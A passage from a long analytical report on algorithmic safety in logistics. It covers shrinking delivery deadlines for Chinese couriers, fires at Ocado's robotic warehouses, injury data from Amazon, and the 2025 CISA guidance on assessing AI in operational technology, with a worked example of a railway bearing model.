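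The station manager's account fits a management decision at least as well as it fits a model that retrains regularly. He remembered three "speed up" notices from Meituan between 2016 and 2019 and described two cuts, of 15 and 7 minutes. A regularly retrained model would more likely produce many small changes, although managers may have based their decisions on its results. Deliveries could also have become faster because more riders were available or because the software combined orders better. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that improvements to the software let four riders do work that had needed five.

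The loop also needs each cut in the deadline to make riders faster. If they rode the same way whatever the deadline, retraining would keep giving roughly the same estimate. Renwu's interviews suggest that many riders did speed up, at least up to a point. A rider in Shanghai estimated that riding against traffic saved him five minutes per delivery.

Meituan could test the claim with its own records by training one model on trips from 2016 and another on trips from 2018, then using both to estimate delivery times for the same orders with the same number of riders available. If the second model's estimates were shorter, the company could check how much of the difference came from trips on which riders sped or rode against traffic.

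Accuracy checks can reveal model drift, but they would not expose this problem because riders work hard to meet the predicted delivery times. If the model allows 38 minutes and riders run red lights to arrive in 37, its prediction looks accurate.

### A loop in numbers, and what stops it

Suppose that riders rush to beat each deadline and that every retraining sets the new one at 95% of the last. Starting from 60 minutes, the deadline after $n$ rounds is

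$$D_n = 60 \times 0.95^n$$

After eight rounds the allowed time is 39.8 minutes, and after nine it is 37.8, just below the 38 minutes that Meituan allowed in 2018. The example shows that a series of small cuts, none of which would look alarming, can remove more than a third of the time. It does not show that the real deadlines fell this way, because the 95% is invented.

The simplest safeguard is a floor below which the deadline may not fall. It can be a fixed number, or the platform can calculate it from the time a law-abiding rider needs. Suppose the food takes 15 minutes to prepare, the three-kilometre ride takes 12 minutes at an average of 15 km/h, including stops at lights, and parking, lifts and other orders take another 15 minutes. The floor would then be 42 minutes.

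| Retraining rounds | No safeguard | Fixed floor of 45 minutes | Floor based on lawful riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| 6 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
| 9 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| 12 | 32.4 | 45.0 | 42.0 |

The calculation must use a realistic average speed. If it assumed that couriers ride nonstop at the legal maximum of 25 km/h, the floor would be only 37 minutes.

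Another safeguard is to leave rule-breaking trips out of the training data. Suppose riders broke the rules on 60 trips, which averaged 36 minutes, and obeyed them on 40, which averaged 46. The average of all 100 trips is 40 minutes, and excluding the rule-breaking trips raises it to 46. But satellite tracks may not show whether a rider ran a red light, and the lawful trips may be the easy ones if riders mostly break the rules when an order is running late. These problems make the filter easier to undermine than a minimum delivery time, though a minimum is cruder.

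Meituan described a partial safeguard in September 2021. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the company calculates four times for each order and uses the longest:

$$D = \max(m,\ p_{\text{city}},\ p_{\text{steps}},\ p_{\text{distance}})$$

The learned estimate is $m$. The other three are "protection times", which reflect conditions in the city, how long each step of a delivery typically takes, and the distance. If $m$ is 34 minutes and the others are 36, 39 and 38, the rider gets the longest of the four, 39 minutes, and still gets 39 if rushed trips lower $m$ to 31.

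This protects riders only if rushed trips do not also shorten the protection times. The time based on typical steps seems the most vulnerable, because riders who hurry shorten the typical time for each step. It is unclear from Meituan's description whether any of the three times has a fixed minimum.

### Does time pressure cause crashes?

Police figures show that courier work was dangerous but give little information about what caused the crashes. In Shanghai, 117 crashes involving parcel and meal couriers killed 9 people and injured 134 in 2017, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020). 人物 reports that police in Chengdu recorded 196 accidents involving meal riders over seven months of 2018, with 155 people killed or injured.

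Neither count shows how the risk changed as deadlines fell. Measuring that would require crashes per million deliveries or kilometres over several years. If crashes rise by 50% while orders double, the risk per order falls by a quarter. A comparison would also have to account for the scooters, since none of the riders Renwu interviewed had one that met the 2019 standard, and most of the scooters could reach about 40 km/h.

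Direct observation gives better evidence about motives. In November 2022, 文 (2022), a reporter for China's Legal Daily, described one rider's lunchtime round in Beijing. He had 50 minutes for four orders, and collecting them took 12. To deliver them in the remaining 38 minutes, he ran two red lights, rode against the traffic three times and repeatedly exceeded 50 km/h. He said the penalties for being late could exceed his earnings. A single round can't establish how common such riding was, but it shows that the pressure outlasted the reforms of 2020 and 2021.

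*感知算法控制对零工工作者安全绩效的非线性影响*, a study of algorithmic control and safety by 范, 刘 and colleagues, surveyed 351 ride-hailing drivers in southern China. Safety improved as drivers' perceived control by the platform rose from low to moderate, then worsened as it rose further. The researchers attribute the decline to mental exhaustion. The study covers car drivers on a single platform and measures perceived control rather than deadlines or crashes, so it supports a link between deadlines and crashes only indirectly. It also suggests that removing all control would not be the safest choice.

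Riders may also hurry because they earn money for each order. Longer deadlines would not remove that incentive, because a rider who runs a red light could still fit in another delivery.

### From extra minutes to the end of fines

Both platforms responded within days of Renwu's report. Ele.me let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics said passed responsibility to customers. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexibility and promised more time in bad weather. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) attributes the changes to media exposure. Riders pointed out that the platforms still gave them unrealistic directions.

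In July 2021, seven Chinese government agencies issued guidelines urging platforms to relax deadlines and guarantee riders at least the minimum wage. Meituan then published its four-estimate rule. It also said it was working on giving riders extra time for events such as restaurant delays, and on showing customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute.

Some remedies worked poorly when riders carried several orders. Riders interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) said they could report a slow restaurant up to twice and gain six minutes each time, but only for that order. A rider kept waiting for 15 minutes could get 12 extra minutes for the reported order but none for the other meals in the box.

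The platforms took longer to end fines for late deliveries. Meituan began replacing them for some station riders in 2022 and tested the change with freelancers in Quanzhou from December 2024. Both Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale had ended the fines completely by November 2026, according to *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026), a report on agreements between platforms and China's national trade union federation. Eighteen companies signed such agreements, which cover more than 25 million workers in meal delivery, parcels, ride-hailing and online freight.

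Riders still face some pressure to deliver on time, though the current schemes are gentler than halving the fee for a one-minute delay. Meituan now deducts points instead of money, and riders who lose too many must attend training or stop taking orders for a time. For a full-time rider, losing a day's work could cost more than several of the old fines. Taobao Flash Sale pays extra to riders with high service scores, which late deliveries lower.

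The best evidence on the change comes from pilot cities, where late orders rose by about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12% after the fines ended, according to *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), a report by the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网. One rider told the site that he no longer panicked at red lights. If these figures are accurate, the platforms had been penalizing riders severely for a small gain in punctuality. The report does not give crash rates, which would be a better test. Because cities ended the fines at different times, researchers could compare crashes per million orders between cities that ended them early and those that ended them late.

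Riders also get more time for delays they cannot control. During one spell of heavy rain in Tianjin, riders had about 50 minutes for orders that normally allowed 30, a rider told Xinhua (*From deadlines to rest stops*, 2026). Since July 2026, the app in parts of Suzhou has measured how long riders wait at red lights and added that time to the deadline. The platforms later promised trials in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026).

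Meituan describes a slightly different version, which adds the average waiting time at each junction (云飞 (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*). If the app adds an average of 45 seconds to every trip, a rider who runs a light that stays red for 90 seconds keeps the extra time and also saves the wait. Running the light would gain the rider nothing against the deadline if the app added only the time actually spent waiting. Meituan partly offsets this by rewarding riders who obey traffic rules. In 2025 it paid 70 million yuan in nearly 1.28 million such rewards, or about 55 yuan each. It also forces riders to log off after 12 hours of working on orders.

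National policy has moved from urging companies to relax deadlines towards negotiation over the rules. Guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to hear from unions and workers' representatives when they change how they assign orders, set prices or estimate delivery times. This may help with a problem 赵 describes, in which the first company to relax its rules loses out to competitors. Enforcement is less certain, because the union federation still has to extend the agreements to local branches and to the contractors that employ many riders.

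### From scooters to vans and trucks

The methods for predicting delivery times carry over to parcels fairly easily. *DeepETA*, by Wu and Wu, describes a neural network built for Cainiao, a Chinese parcel logistics company, to estimate arrival times on trips with many stops. Evidence that parcel deadlines have tightened through the same loop is much weaker. The agreements of November 2026 include parcel and freight companies, but the terms reported for them mostly concern pay, commissions and complaints. The delivery company SF, for example, promised 30 days' notice of major changes that affect workers' income. The East is Read's *Couriers in control* describes research on couriers who used informal arrangements to cope with rigid deadlines. This shows that the couriers were under pressure, but not that their deadlines were getting shorter.

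On a parcel van, a loop would probably show up in the number of stops rather than in minutes per order. Suppose a driver has 180 stops in nine hours, or three minutes for each. The driver skips breaks and parks illegally to finish early, so the planner adds 5% more stops. After four such increases, the driver has about 219 stops and less than two and a half minutes for each. The shift is still nine hours long, so a limit on working time would not reveal the change. To check for this on vans delivering for a company such as Amazon, an investigator would need several years of planned stops per shift, along with records of breaks, speeding and crashes.

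Long-distance trucks have a stricter limit on driving hours, but route planners check that limit against estimated driving times, which can be too short if past drivers sped. If each leg takes 54 minutes at lawful speeds, ten legs fill a nine-hour limit exactly. A planner that has learned from speeding drivers that a leg takes 49 minutes will accept eleven legs. A driver who obeys the speed limits would then need 594 minutes, which is 54 minutes over the legal maximum.

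Carriers are better placed than meal platforms to prevent this because many already collect speeds from their trucks. They can remove speeding trips from the training data, or set a minimum time for each leg based on its speed limits and normal traffic. They can also check whether the drivers who most often finish on time are the ones who speed or miss breaks. If so, the schedule is probably too tight, even if nearly every delivery arrives on time.

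## Warehouse robots: fires at Ocado and injuries at Amazon

Warehouse robots can cause harm suddenly, in a fire or a collision, or gradually, by speeding up the work of the people beside them. Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells warehouse technology, has had two fires that started with its robots. At Amazon, the dispute is mainly about sprains, strains and other injuries from fast, repetitive work. Investigators did not publicly blame a learned model for any of these cases.

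### Ocado's grid

Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England, had two storage grids, one chilled and one at room temperature. Each was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Robots guided by a private radio network travelled along the top of each grid and picked groceries from it. In a traditional warehouse, aisles for forklift trucks separate the racks. The grids had no such gaps, and Ocado did not design them for people to enter.

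These details come from Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019), the first of two reports to the body that oversees the local fire service. The layout saves space but puts a lot of fuel where firefighters cannot reach it.

### Andover, February 2019

The fire started at night, while a robot was charging. The times below come from the fire service's review, which had access to Ocado's security footage.

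| Time on 5 February | Event | Minutes since the fire started |
|---|---|---|
| 1:41 am | Electrical arcing starts a fire at a charging robot | 0 |
| 2:15 am | An engineer sees the fire | 34 |
| 2:26 am | The sprinklers come on | 45 |
| Soon afterwards | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes | Not given |
| About 2:45 am | Staff call the fire service | About 60 |

An electrical fault in a charging unit at the edge of the room-temperature grid set fire to the plastic lid of a robot, according to Reuters' *Electrical fault caused fire at Ocado distribution centre* (2019). Ocado later said that the lid had no practical purpose. The warehouse had a system that sampled the air for early signs of fire, but it raised no alarm. The engineers tried to put the fire out themselves before calling for help.

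On the first day, Ocado believed the fire was contained in a corner of the grid. It spread that night and brought down part of the roof, according to Ocado Group's *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019). Seven fire services fought it over four days, and some residents had to leave their homes. The building was a total loss, though Ocado reported no injuries.

The hardware and the emergency response both failed at Andover, but the software directing the robots could have worked perfectly throughout. The fire grew significantly during the five minutes without sprinklers, and the fire service considered this a significant factor in its failure to control the fire.

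Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *PRESENTATION* (2019), the second report, concludes that firefighters could not have saved the building, given what had already gone wrong. This does not mean its loss was inevitable from 1:41. The fire service was partly judging its own work, and it campaigns for sprinklers, so both conclusions suited it. But the footage and sprinkler records make the basic sequence of events hard to dispute.

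Ocado wrote off £111.8 million for the warehouse and related assets, according to Ocado Group's *Final Results* for the 2019 financial year. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reports that the company planned to cut 400 jobs. By November 2021, Ocado had recorded £206.3 million in insurance income, which covered rebuilding and lost business as well as the written-off assets, according to Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2022).

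After the fire, Ocado removed the lids from its robots and added smoke detectors close to where a fire might start. It also planned to put heat sensors in the room-temperature grids, as the chilled grids already had them. No other Ocado warehouse used the type of charging unit that had failed.

### Erith, July 2021

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. This time the sprinklers worked and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). About 800 staff had left the building before firefighters arrived, and nobody was reported hurt. Even so, about 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control, as London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records.

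Ocado credits the fire protection it added after 2019 with limiting the damage at Erith. That is plausible, but the Erith fire also happened around midday with hundreds of people on site, while the Andover fire began in the middle of the night. Leaving the sprinklers on at Erith may have helped as much as any new equipment.

Ocado's accounts of the disruption do not quite match. Ten days after the fire, it said the warehouse had already sent out its first orders, but in its annual results it reported a full closure of two weeks, followed by reduced capacity for the rest of the year. It estimated about £10 million in lost stock, equipment and other direct costs, and another £10 million in operating losses. It expected insurance to cover about half of the total.

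In October 2021, an independent report concluded that the collision was "highly unusual and unlikely". According to Ocado Group, it was the only collision with such an outcome in billions of moves by that model of robot at Erith. Ocado modified the robots to prevent a repeat and says its newer model could not collide in this way.

Ocado did not say in its summary what caused the collision. The control software may have sent two robots into the same space, a robot may have slipped out of position, or a part may have broken. Ocado's decision to modify the robots suggests that at least some of the fault was in their hardware or onboard software, but outsiders cannot be sure.

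An event that happens once in billions of moves may still be too frequent. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 robots that each make a move every ten seconds for 20 hours a day, or about 2.6 billion moves a year in total. If one move in 5 billion ends in a fire, the warehouse has one about every two years, and a company with 20 such warehouses has about ten a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why the modification matters more than the rarity of the original collision.

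### How robots changed the job at Amazon

In Amazon's conventional warehouses, workers walk between shelves to collect items, while in its robotic ones, wheeled robots carry the shelves to workers, who stay at a workstation and take out the items. Amazon had more than 200,000 of these robots in the United States by the end of 2019, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Fortune (2019).

The robots do much of the walking and heavy lifting, but they remove the pause between one item and the next. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal reported that workers had to handle about 100 items an hour in conventional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones, or one every 9 seconds (Carrier Management, 2020). Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, told Reveal that injuries will increase if robots move products faster and workers have to keep up.

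Warehouse operators set the targets, not the robots. They commonly use algorithms to calculate productivity rates, then compare these with data from each worker's handheld device, according to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon workers' experiences. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site actually achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. This should prevent impossible targets, but if workers rush to meet one target, they could raise the next, creating a loop like the one critics describe for Chinese couriers. No public evidence shows whether this has happened.

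### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, researchers at three business schools, compared injuries in Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. Their data covered more than 140 US warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work, as often happens after broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties instead.

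George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The increase in non-severe injuries was particularly sharp during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People in robotic warehouses described the job as less physically exhausting but more repetitive, with much higher targets, sometimes two to three times as high. This supports an explanation for the two results: robots take over tasks that cause falls and heavy-lifting injuries, while workers repeat the same few movements more often.

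Whether robots reduce the total number of injuries depends on how common each kind was to begin with. If a conventional warehouse has $s$ severe and $m$ non-severe injuries, a robotic one of the same size would have

$$0.60\,s + 1.77\,m$$

This is lower than $s + m$ only if severe injuries are at least 1.9 times as common as non-severe ones. Suppose a conventional warehouse has 50 severe and 30 non-severe injuries a year. With robots, it would have 30 severe and about 53 non-severe, so the total would rise from 80 to 83. Many people would still consider that an improvement, since 20 fewer workers would be hurt badly enough to miss work.

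Managers at robotic warehouses may also have been better able to find light work for injured people, which would move some injuries from the severe category to the non-severe one without making them any milder. In the example, 20 such cases would account for the whole fall in severe injuries and most of the rise in non-severe ones. The busy-period results and the workers' posts suggest that pace also played a part, but a count based on missed work cannot separate the two explanations. Medical diagnoses would help because they don't depend on whether the injured worker stays at home or does light work.

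By contrast, a report by SOC, a coalition of unions, quoted by OnLabor, reported that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its non-robotic facilities. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement, since union counts of serious injuries often include cases that led to light duty. But given the researchers' percentages, this difference would produce a 54% increase only if non-severe injuries were about four times as common as severe ones in conventional warehouses.

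Other differences between the buildings probably matter too. Robotic warehouses may be newer, busier or have more inexperienced staff, and a simple comparison of injury rates can't separate these effects from those of the robots. Reveal avoided part of this problem by following one warehouse in Tracy, California, where the rate of serious injuries almost quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. But other things could also have changed at that site in those years. The 40% reduction comes from a more careful study of many sites, though it covers robots and targets from 2020 or earlier.

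### The Senate investigation and Amazon's reply

In December 2024, the Democratic-led staff of the US Senate HELP Committee published the results of an 18-month investigation into Amazon's warehouses. They interviewed 135 workers and received more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, but only 285 documents from Amazon. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) concludes that the company's demand for speed injures workers and that Amazon knew this.

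According to the committee's analysis, Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The committee also found that, every year for seven years, the risk of injury at Amazon was almost double the risk at other companies' warehouses. Both figures can be correct because the industry average includes Amazon. For example, if Amazon employed half the industry's workers and had 6 injuries per 100 workers, while other companies had 3, the average would be 4.5 and Amazon would be 33% above it.

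One of the main disputes is over which benchmark to use. Amazon compares its large warehouses with those of employers with more than 1,000 workers, because its own buildings in that comparison average 1,400. Comparing similar buildings is reasonable, but Amazon must employ many of the workers in that group, so it is partly comparing itself with itself. Amazon also points out that its courier operations had 6.3 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, below the industry average of 9.7, but this does not address complaints about its warehouses.

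The committee's strongest evidence is Amazon's own research. In 2020, an internal study called Project Soteria examined two temporary pandemic policies, which gave workers more time off and paused discipline for those who missed speed targets. It found that both reduced the risk of injury and recommended keeping them. Amazon's leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Amazon says that its economists found the study flawed and that the company never used it.

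A 2021 study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a worker who picks items from shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a lower-back injury increased. The Washington Post reported this figure in *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each item takes one movement, a worker who picks 400 items an hour reaches that number in just under five hours.

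Amazon says the project tested whether forced breaks would slow the work and reduce injuries, and found that they did not. The committee objects that Amazon never limited the number of movements. Short breaks do not test such a limit if workers still make as many movements in a shift, so Amazon's result does not show that a limit would fail.

Amazon's best evidence is a court case in Washington state. After six weeks of testimony, a judge dismissed the state's citations and ruled that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says an appeal failed. The ruling has an advantage over a report by one party's staff because both sides could challenge each other's experts, but it does not establish that the pace was safe.

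Amazon also argues that its injury rates fell while its deliveries became faster. From 2019 to 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28%, and the rate of injuries that caused missed work fell by 75%. However, Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and to fewer steps in the process. If so, delivery speed is weak evidence of how fast each person works.

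Those two percentages may also conceal an increase in milder injuries. Let $p$ be the share of recordable injuries in 2019 that caused missed work. The rate of all other recordable injuries then changed by a factor of

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.25\,p}{1-p}$$

This is greater than 1 if $p$ was above about 37%. For example, if half of all recordable injuries in 2019 caused missed work, the rate of the rest rose by 19%. That would resemble the pattern Burtch and his colleagues found, and it would again be unclear whether injuries became milder or managers found more light work for injured workers.

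### Why collision standards do not cover pace

The main international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, also covers many mobile robots. Where people and robots share a floor, the standard generally requires sensors that detect a person in the robot's path and brakes that stop the robot in time. Operators can instead fence off an area and run robots there without such sensors, if they control who enters.

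The sensors have to see at least as far as the robot needs to stop. For a speed $v$, a reaction time $t$ and a braking rate $a$, that distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot that travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2.4 metres to stop. At half the speed, it needs 0.7 metres. No sensor can prevent a collision if someone steps out from behind a shelf within the robot's stopping distance, so robots have to slow down near blind corners or stay behind a fence.

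Amazon fenced off the robots in the warehouse that Fortune visited. An employee who had to go inside the fence, to pick up a fallen toy or clear a traffic jam, wore a belt that signalled nearby robots to stop and others to slow down or change route. Such a belt protects the employee only if its signal reaches the robots, so a safe design would also stop them if the signal were lost, for example because of a flat battery or deliberate jamming.

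No publicly documented warehouse accident appears to have resulted from manipulated sensors or models. Injury records would probably not reveal one, though, because they typically describe the injury and the task, not the data a robot received.

Robots that pass every collision test can still be part of a system that injures people. The tests cover contact between a robot and a person, but a strained back comes from thousands of movements at a workstation, without any contact with a robot. Under European machinery law, designers should avoid letting a machine set the pace of work, but the employer usually decides how many items a person must handle.

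Amazon's workstation software now directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height where possible. The company says this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. If that force is proportional to the number of items handled, working about 5% faster would cancel the benefit.

The scheduling software already decides when each shelf arrives, so it could also limit a worker's movements. It could count them and, as the total approached 1,940, send shelves more slowly or alert a manager to move the worker to a different task. Amazon would then need more workstations or staff to handle the same orders. The right limit is also uncertain, because Project Elderwand's estimate was for the lower back, and a shoulder or wrist may tolerate fewer repetitions.

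## Judging the risk before use: the 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

Accidents revealed that Norfolk Southern's monitoring desk had no deadline for acting on an alert and that El Faro's storm maps were hours out of date. A risk assessment looks for such weaknesses before a system goes into use. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published guidance on assessing AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. They wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and one agency each from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

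The guidance is mainly about machine learning, language models and AI agents, which can take actions on their own. Operators may also apply it to older statistical and rule-based automation, which would include alarm rules like Norfolk Southern's. It has four principles:

- Understand AI, including how it can fail and what staff need to learn.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established tool would do.
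- Set up governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and audits.
- Build in oversight and failsafes.

The most useful step for a freight operator may be to ask whether an established tool would work instead of AI. For example, a fixed rule to stop any train after a temperature jump like the one at Salem would not have needed a learned model.

### Ten risks and a warning about language models

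The agencies list ten risks: cyberattack, poor data, model drift, decisions that nobody can explain, alarm errors that overload staff, regulatory compliance, dependence on AI, incompatibility with older equipment, added complexity and unreliability. For each, they describe possible effects and point to countermeasures.

The list's ten headings cover faulty data, manipulation and model drift, but not optimisation drift, in which a system accurately pursues the wrong goal, such as ever-shorter delivery times. The list addresses missed failures only indirectly, in a warning that staff who depend on AI may overlook safety information that the AI has missed.

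In discussing unreliability, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main reason is that these models can produce plausible but false answers. They also note that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and that the reasoning behind an answer is often hard to audit.

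Language models have improved a great deal in the year since. That weakens the argument about false answers more than the one about auditing, because an investigator would still need to know why a wagon had stayed in service. The warning also allows other uses, such as drafting a maintenance report, but the boundary can be hard to see. If a language model sorts defect reports by urgency and the workshop only ever reaches the top half of the list, the model is making safety decisions.

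### Data out, people in, and a way back

The agencies recommend a push-based design. Trackside detectors, for example, would send their readings out to a separate server that runs the model and has no standing connection back into the control network. Someone who broke into the server could not use it to reach the signals, but could still falsify a prediction or delete an alert. The design also would not stop wrong readings from reaching the model.

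The guidance also advises operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved. If a model only recommends repairs, staff can put its recommendations through the approval process they already use. Systems that act on their own need more caution, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. Staff should learn to check the model against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses.

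Norfolk Southern had a person in the loop on the night of the East Palestine derailment, but that person missed the alert. An assessment of human oversight therefore has to cover how many alerts the person responsible will receive, how long they will have to respond and whether they can stop a train.

Operators should set performance limits in advance and return to conventional automation or manual work if the AI falls below them. They also need a plan for bypassing the AI, and staff who have kept the skills to work without it.

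### The generator example

The agencies illustrate this with a fictional organisation that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. Its requirements include protected data, a cap on network use and few enough false alarms to avoid tiring staff. The only risk it lists is that "equipment could be replaced prematurely" if the model performs badly.

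That is the result of a false alarm. The example does not mention that a missed failure could cut off a site's power or injure someone beside the machine. The organisation asks for "reliable predictive failure detection", but sets no limit on how many failures the model may miss. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA and its partners call it vital to know how many false alarms and missed failures to expect, and how the false alarms compare with the number of real faults. Only the example omits missed failures, but a busy operator may well copy it and skip the rest of the guidance.

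The targets could also lead to optimisation drift. The organisation could make the model less sensitive so that it orders fewer repairs. This would cut maintenance costs, and would also reduce downtime until a generator broke down.

A fuller assessment would first determine whether the model adds to the existing checks or replaces some of them. It would then identify who could be hurt, estimate both kinds of error, and decide how the operator will check the data, test the model, detect drift and overrule a prediction.

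### A fuller assessment for wagon bearings

Suppose a railroad has 10,000 wagons with eight bearings each and buys a machine learning model to predict bearing failures. Once a week, the model uses each bearing's age, mileage and recent readings from hot bearing detectors to flag any bearing it predicts will fail within 30 days. The figures are invented.

The railroad begins with the hazards:

| What could go wrong | Who could be hurt | What might prevent harm |
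|---|---|---|
| The model rates a failing bearing as sound | The crew and people near the track | Detector alarms and yard inspections |
| The flag comes too late to reach a workshop | The crew and people near the track | An order to stop and inspect |
| The model flags a sound bearing | Staff who inspect it beside the track | Inspecting in a yard when the temperature allows |
| Nobody acts on a flag | The crew and people near the track | A deadline, after which the wagon stops |
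| Managers cut other inspections because the model seems to work | The crew and people near the track | A rule that requires a new assessment first |

A model that predicts bearing failures can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. Suppose 60 bearings a year begin to fail. A wagon can take five days to reach a workshop, so a flag with less notice than that counts as a missed failure. By that standard, the model catches 48 failures and misses 12. It makes about 4.2 million weekly predictions a year. If one in 10,000 wrongly flags a sound bearing, there are 416 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in ten is real.

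Whether this is good enough depends on the checks the railroad already has. Suppose its detectors and inspectors catch 54 of the 60 failing bearings.

| How the railroad uses the model | Failing bearings missed per year |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 |
| As an extra check, with misses unrelated to those of the existing checks | About 1 |
| As an extra check, but it misses the same 6 bearings | 6 |
| In place of the existing checks | 12 |

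The same model could prevent most of the missed failures or double them. Even as an extra check, it might add little because it uses the same surface temperatures as the existing alarms. Including acoustic readings would make the model's mistakes less likely to match those of the existing checks.

If a bearing has had no usable reading for seven days, the software marks it "unknown" rather than "sound", and someone inspects it. Each night a program compares every detector's readings with its neighbours' readings of the same trains to find any detectors that read low. It also checks the axle count against the expected number, since missing one axle can cause every later reading to be assigned to the wrong bearing. The railroad keeps the original readings so that an investigator can look for tampering.

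The agencies recommend testing first on separate equipment and only later in live operation. The railroad could run the model on old records and then on live data for a year, while keeping every existing inspection. Inspectors would not see the predictions during their normal checks, so a flag could not make them look harder. A second person would then promptly examine every flagged bearing.

Finding the missed failures is harder because so few of the 80,000 bearings are failing that a random sample would have to be enormous. A cheaper method is to open every bearing that comes off for some other reason, such as a worn wheel. No detector selected those bearings, so they can include failures the detectors missed.

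A year of data also gives only a rough estimate of how often the model misses failures. If it misses 12 of 60 failing bearings, its long-run miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%. Even if it misses none, the rate could still be as high as 5%. A small railroad with six failing bearings a year would need ten years to see as many failures, or would have to pool its records with other railroads.

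At the expected rate, inspectors would find about three bearings a quarter that the model had missed. To detect drift, the railroad might set a limit of seven, which the count would reach by chance alone in about 3% of quarters. But failures are too rare for the count to give a quick warning. If drift doubled the missed failures to six a quarter, the count would reach seven in only about 39% of quarters.

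Counting alarms provides a faster check. The railroad expects about 36 in four weeks, and random variation would seldom take the total below 18 or above 54. A total outside that range might result from a broken detector, a new type of bearing, an attack or a hot summer. The trial should cover all four seasons to account for the effect of weather.

If either count passes its limit, the railroad goes back to inspecting at fixed intervals until engineers find the cause. This should happen automatically, as the return of the second weekly visual check does under the US track waiver. The railroad must therefore keep its inspectors. It needs them anyway, because without them it would learn of missed failures only when bearings failed on the line.

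Any crew member, inspector or desk analyst may stop a wagon that the model rates as sound. Only a qualified mechanic, not a dispatcher responsible for punctuality, may release a flagged wagon, after examining it and recording the reason. If nobody responds to an urgent flag within ten minutes, the train stops at the next safe place. The model can never cancel an alarm from a hot bearing detector.

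Based on these figures, the railroad should add the model and keep every existing inspection. Even a successful year would not justify dropping any of them.

### What a trucking white paper covers

The trucking industry's own advice focuses on other risks. In *Analysis of the Benefits and Risks of AI for the Transportation Sector*, a white paper for the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, Wilkens and Crawford (2024) name data privacy and legal compliance as two key risks for companies that adopt AI. They discuss criminals' use of AI separately, with examples such as phishing messages and stolen facial recognition data.

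The white paper presents predictive maintenance and route optimisation only as benefits. It describes tools that alert managers "well before problems emerge", but does not discuss problems that emerge without an alert. It also links the accuracy of predictions to the amount of data. More data would help with random errors, but would not correct a fault shared by every sensor.

The white paper is more cautious about self-driving vehicles, which it describes as not reliable enough to guarantee drivers' safety. It also calls for human oversight, particularly of high-risk systems. Its emphasis made some sense in 2024, when many carriers were trying chatbots and few had connected AI to their trucks. But a carrier could follow all three recommended practices (an acceptable-use policy, staff training and compliance with changing laws) without ever checking how many brake failures its model misses.

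### When the EU's AI Act applies

Neither document is binding, but the EU's AI Act is. Its strictest duties for industry apply to "high-risk" systems, whose suppliers must manage risks, check training data, keep records, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

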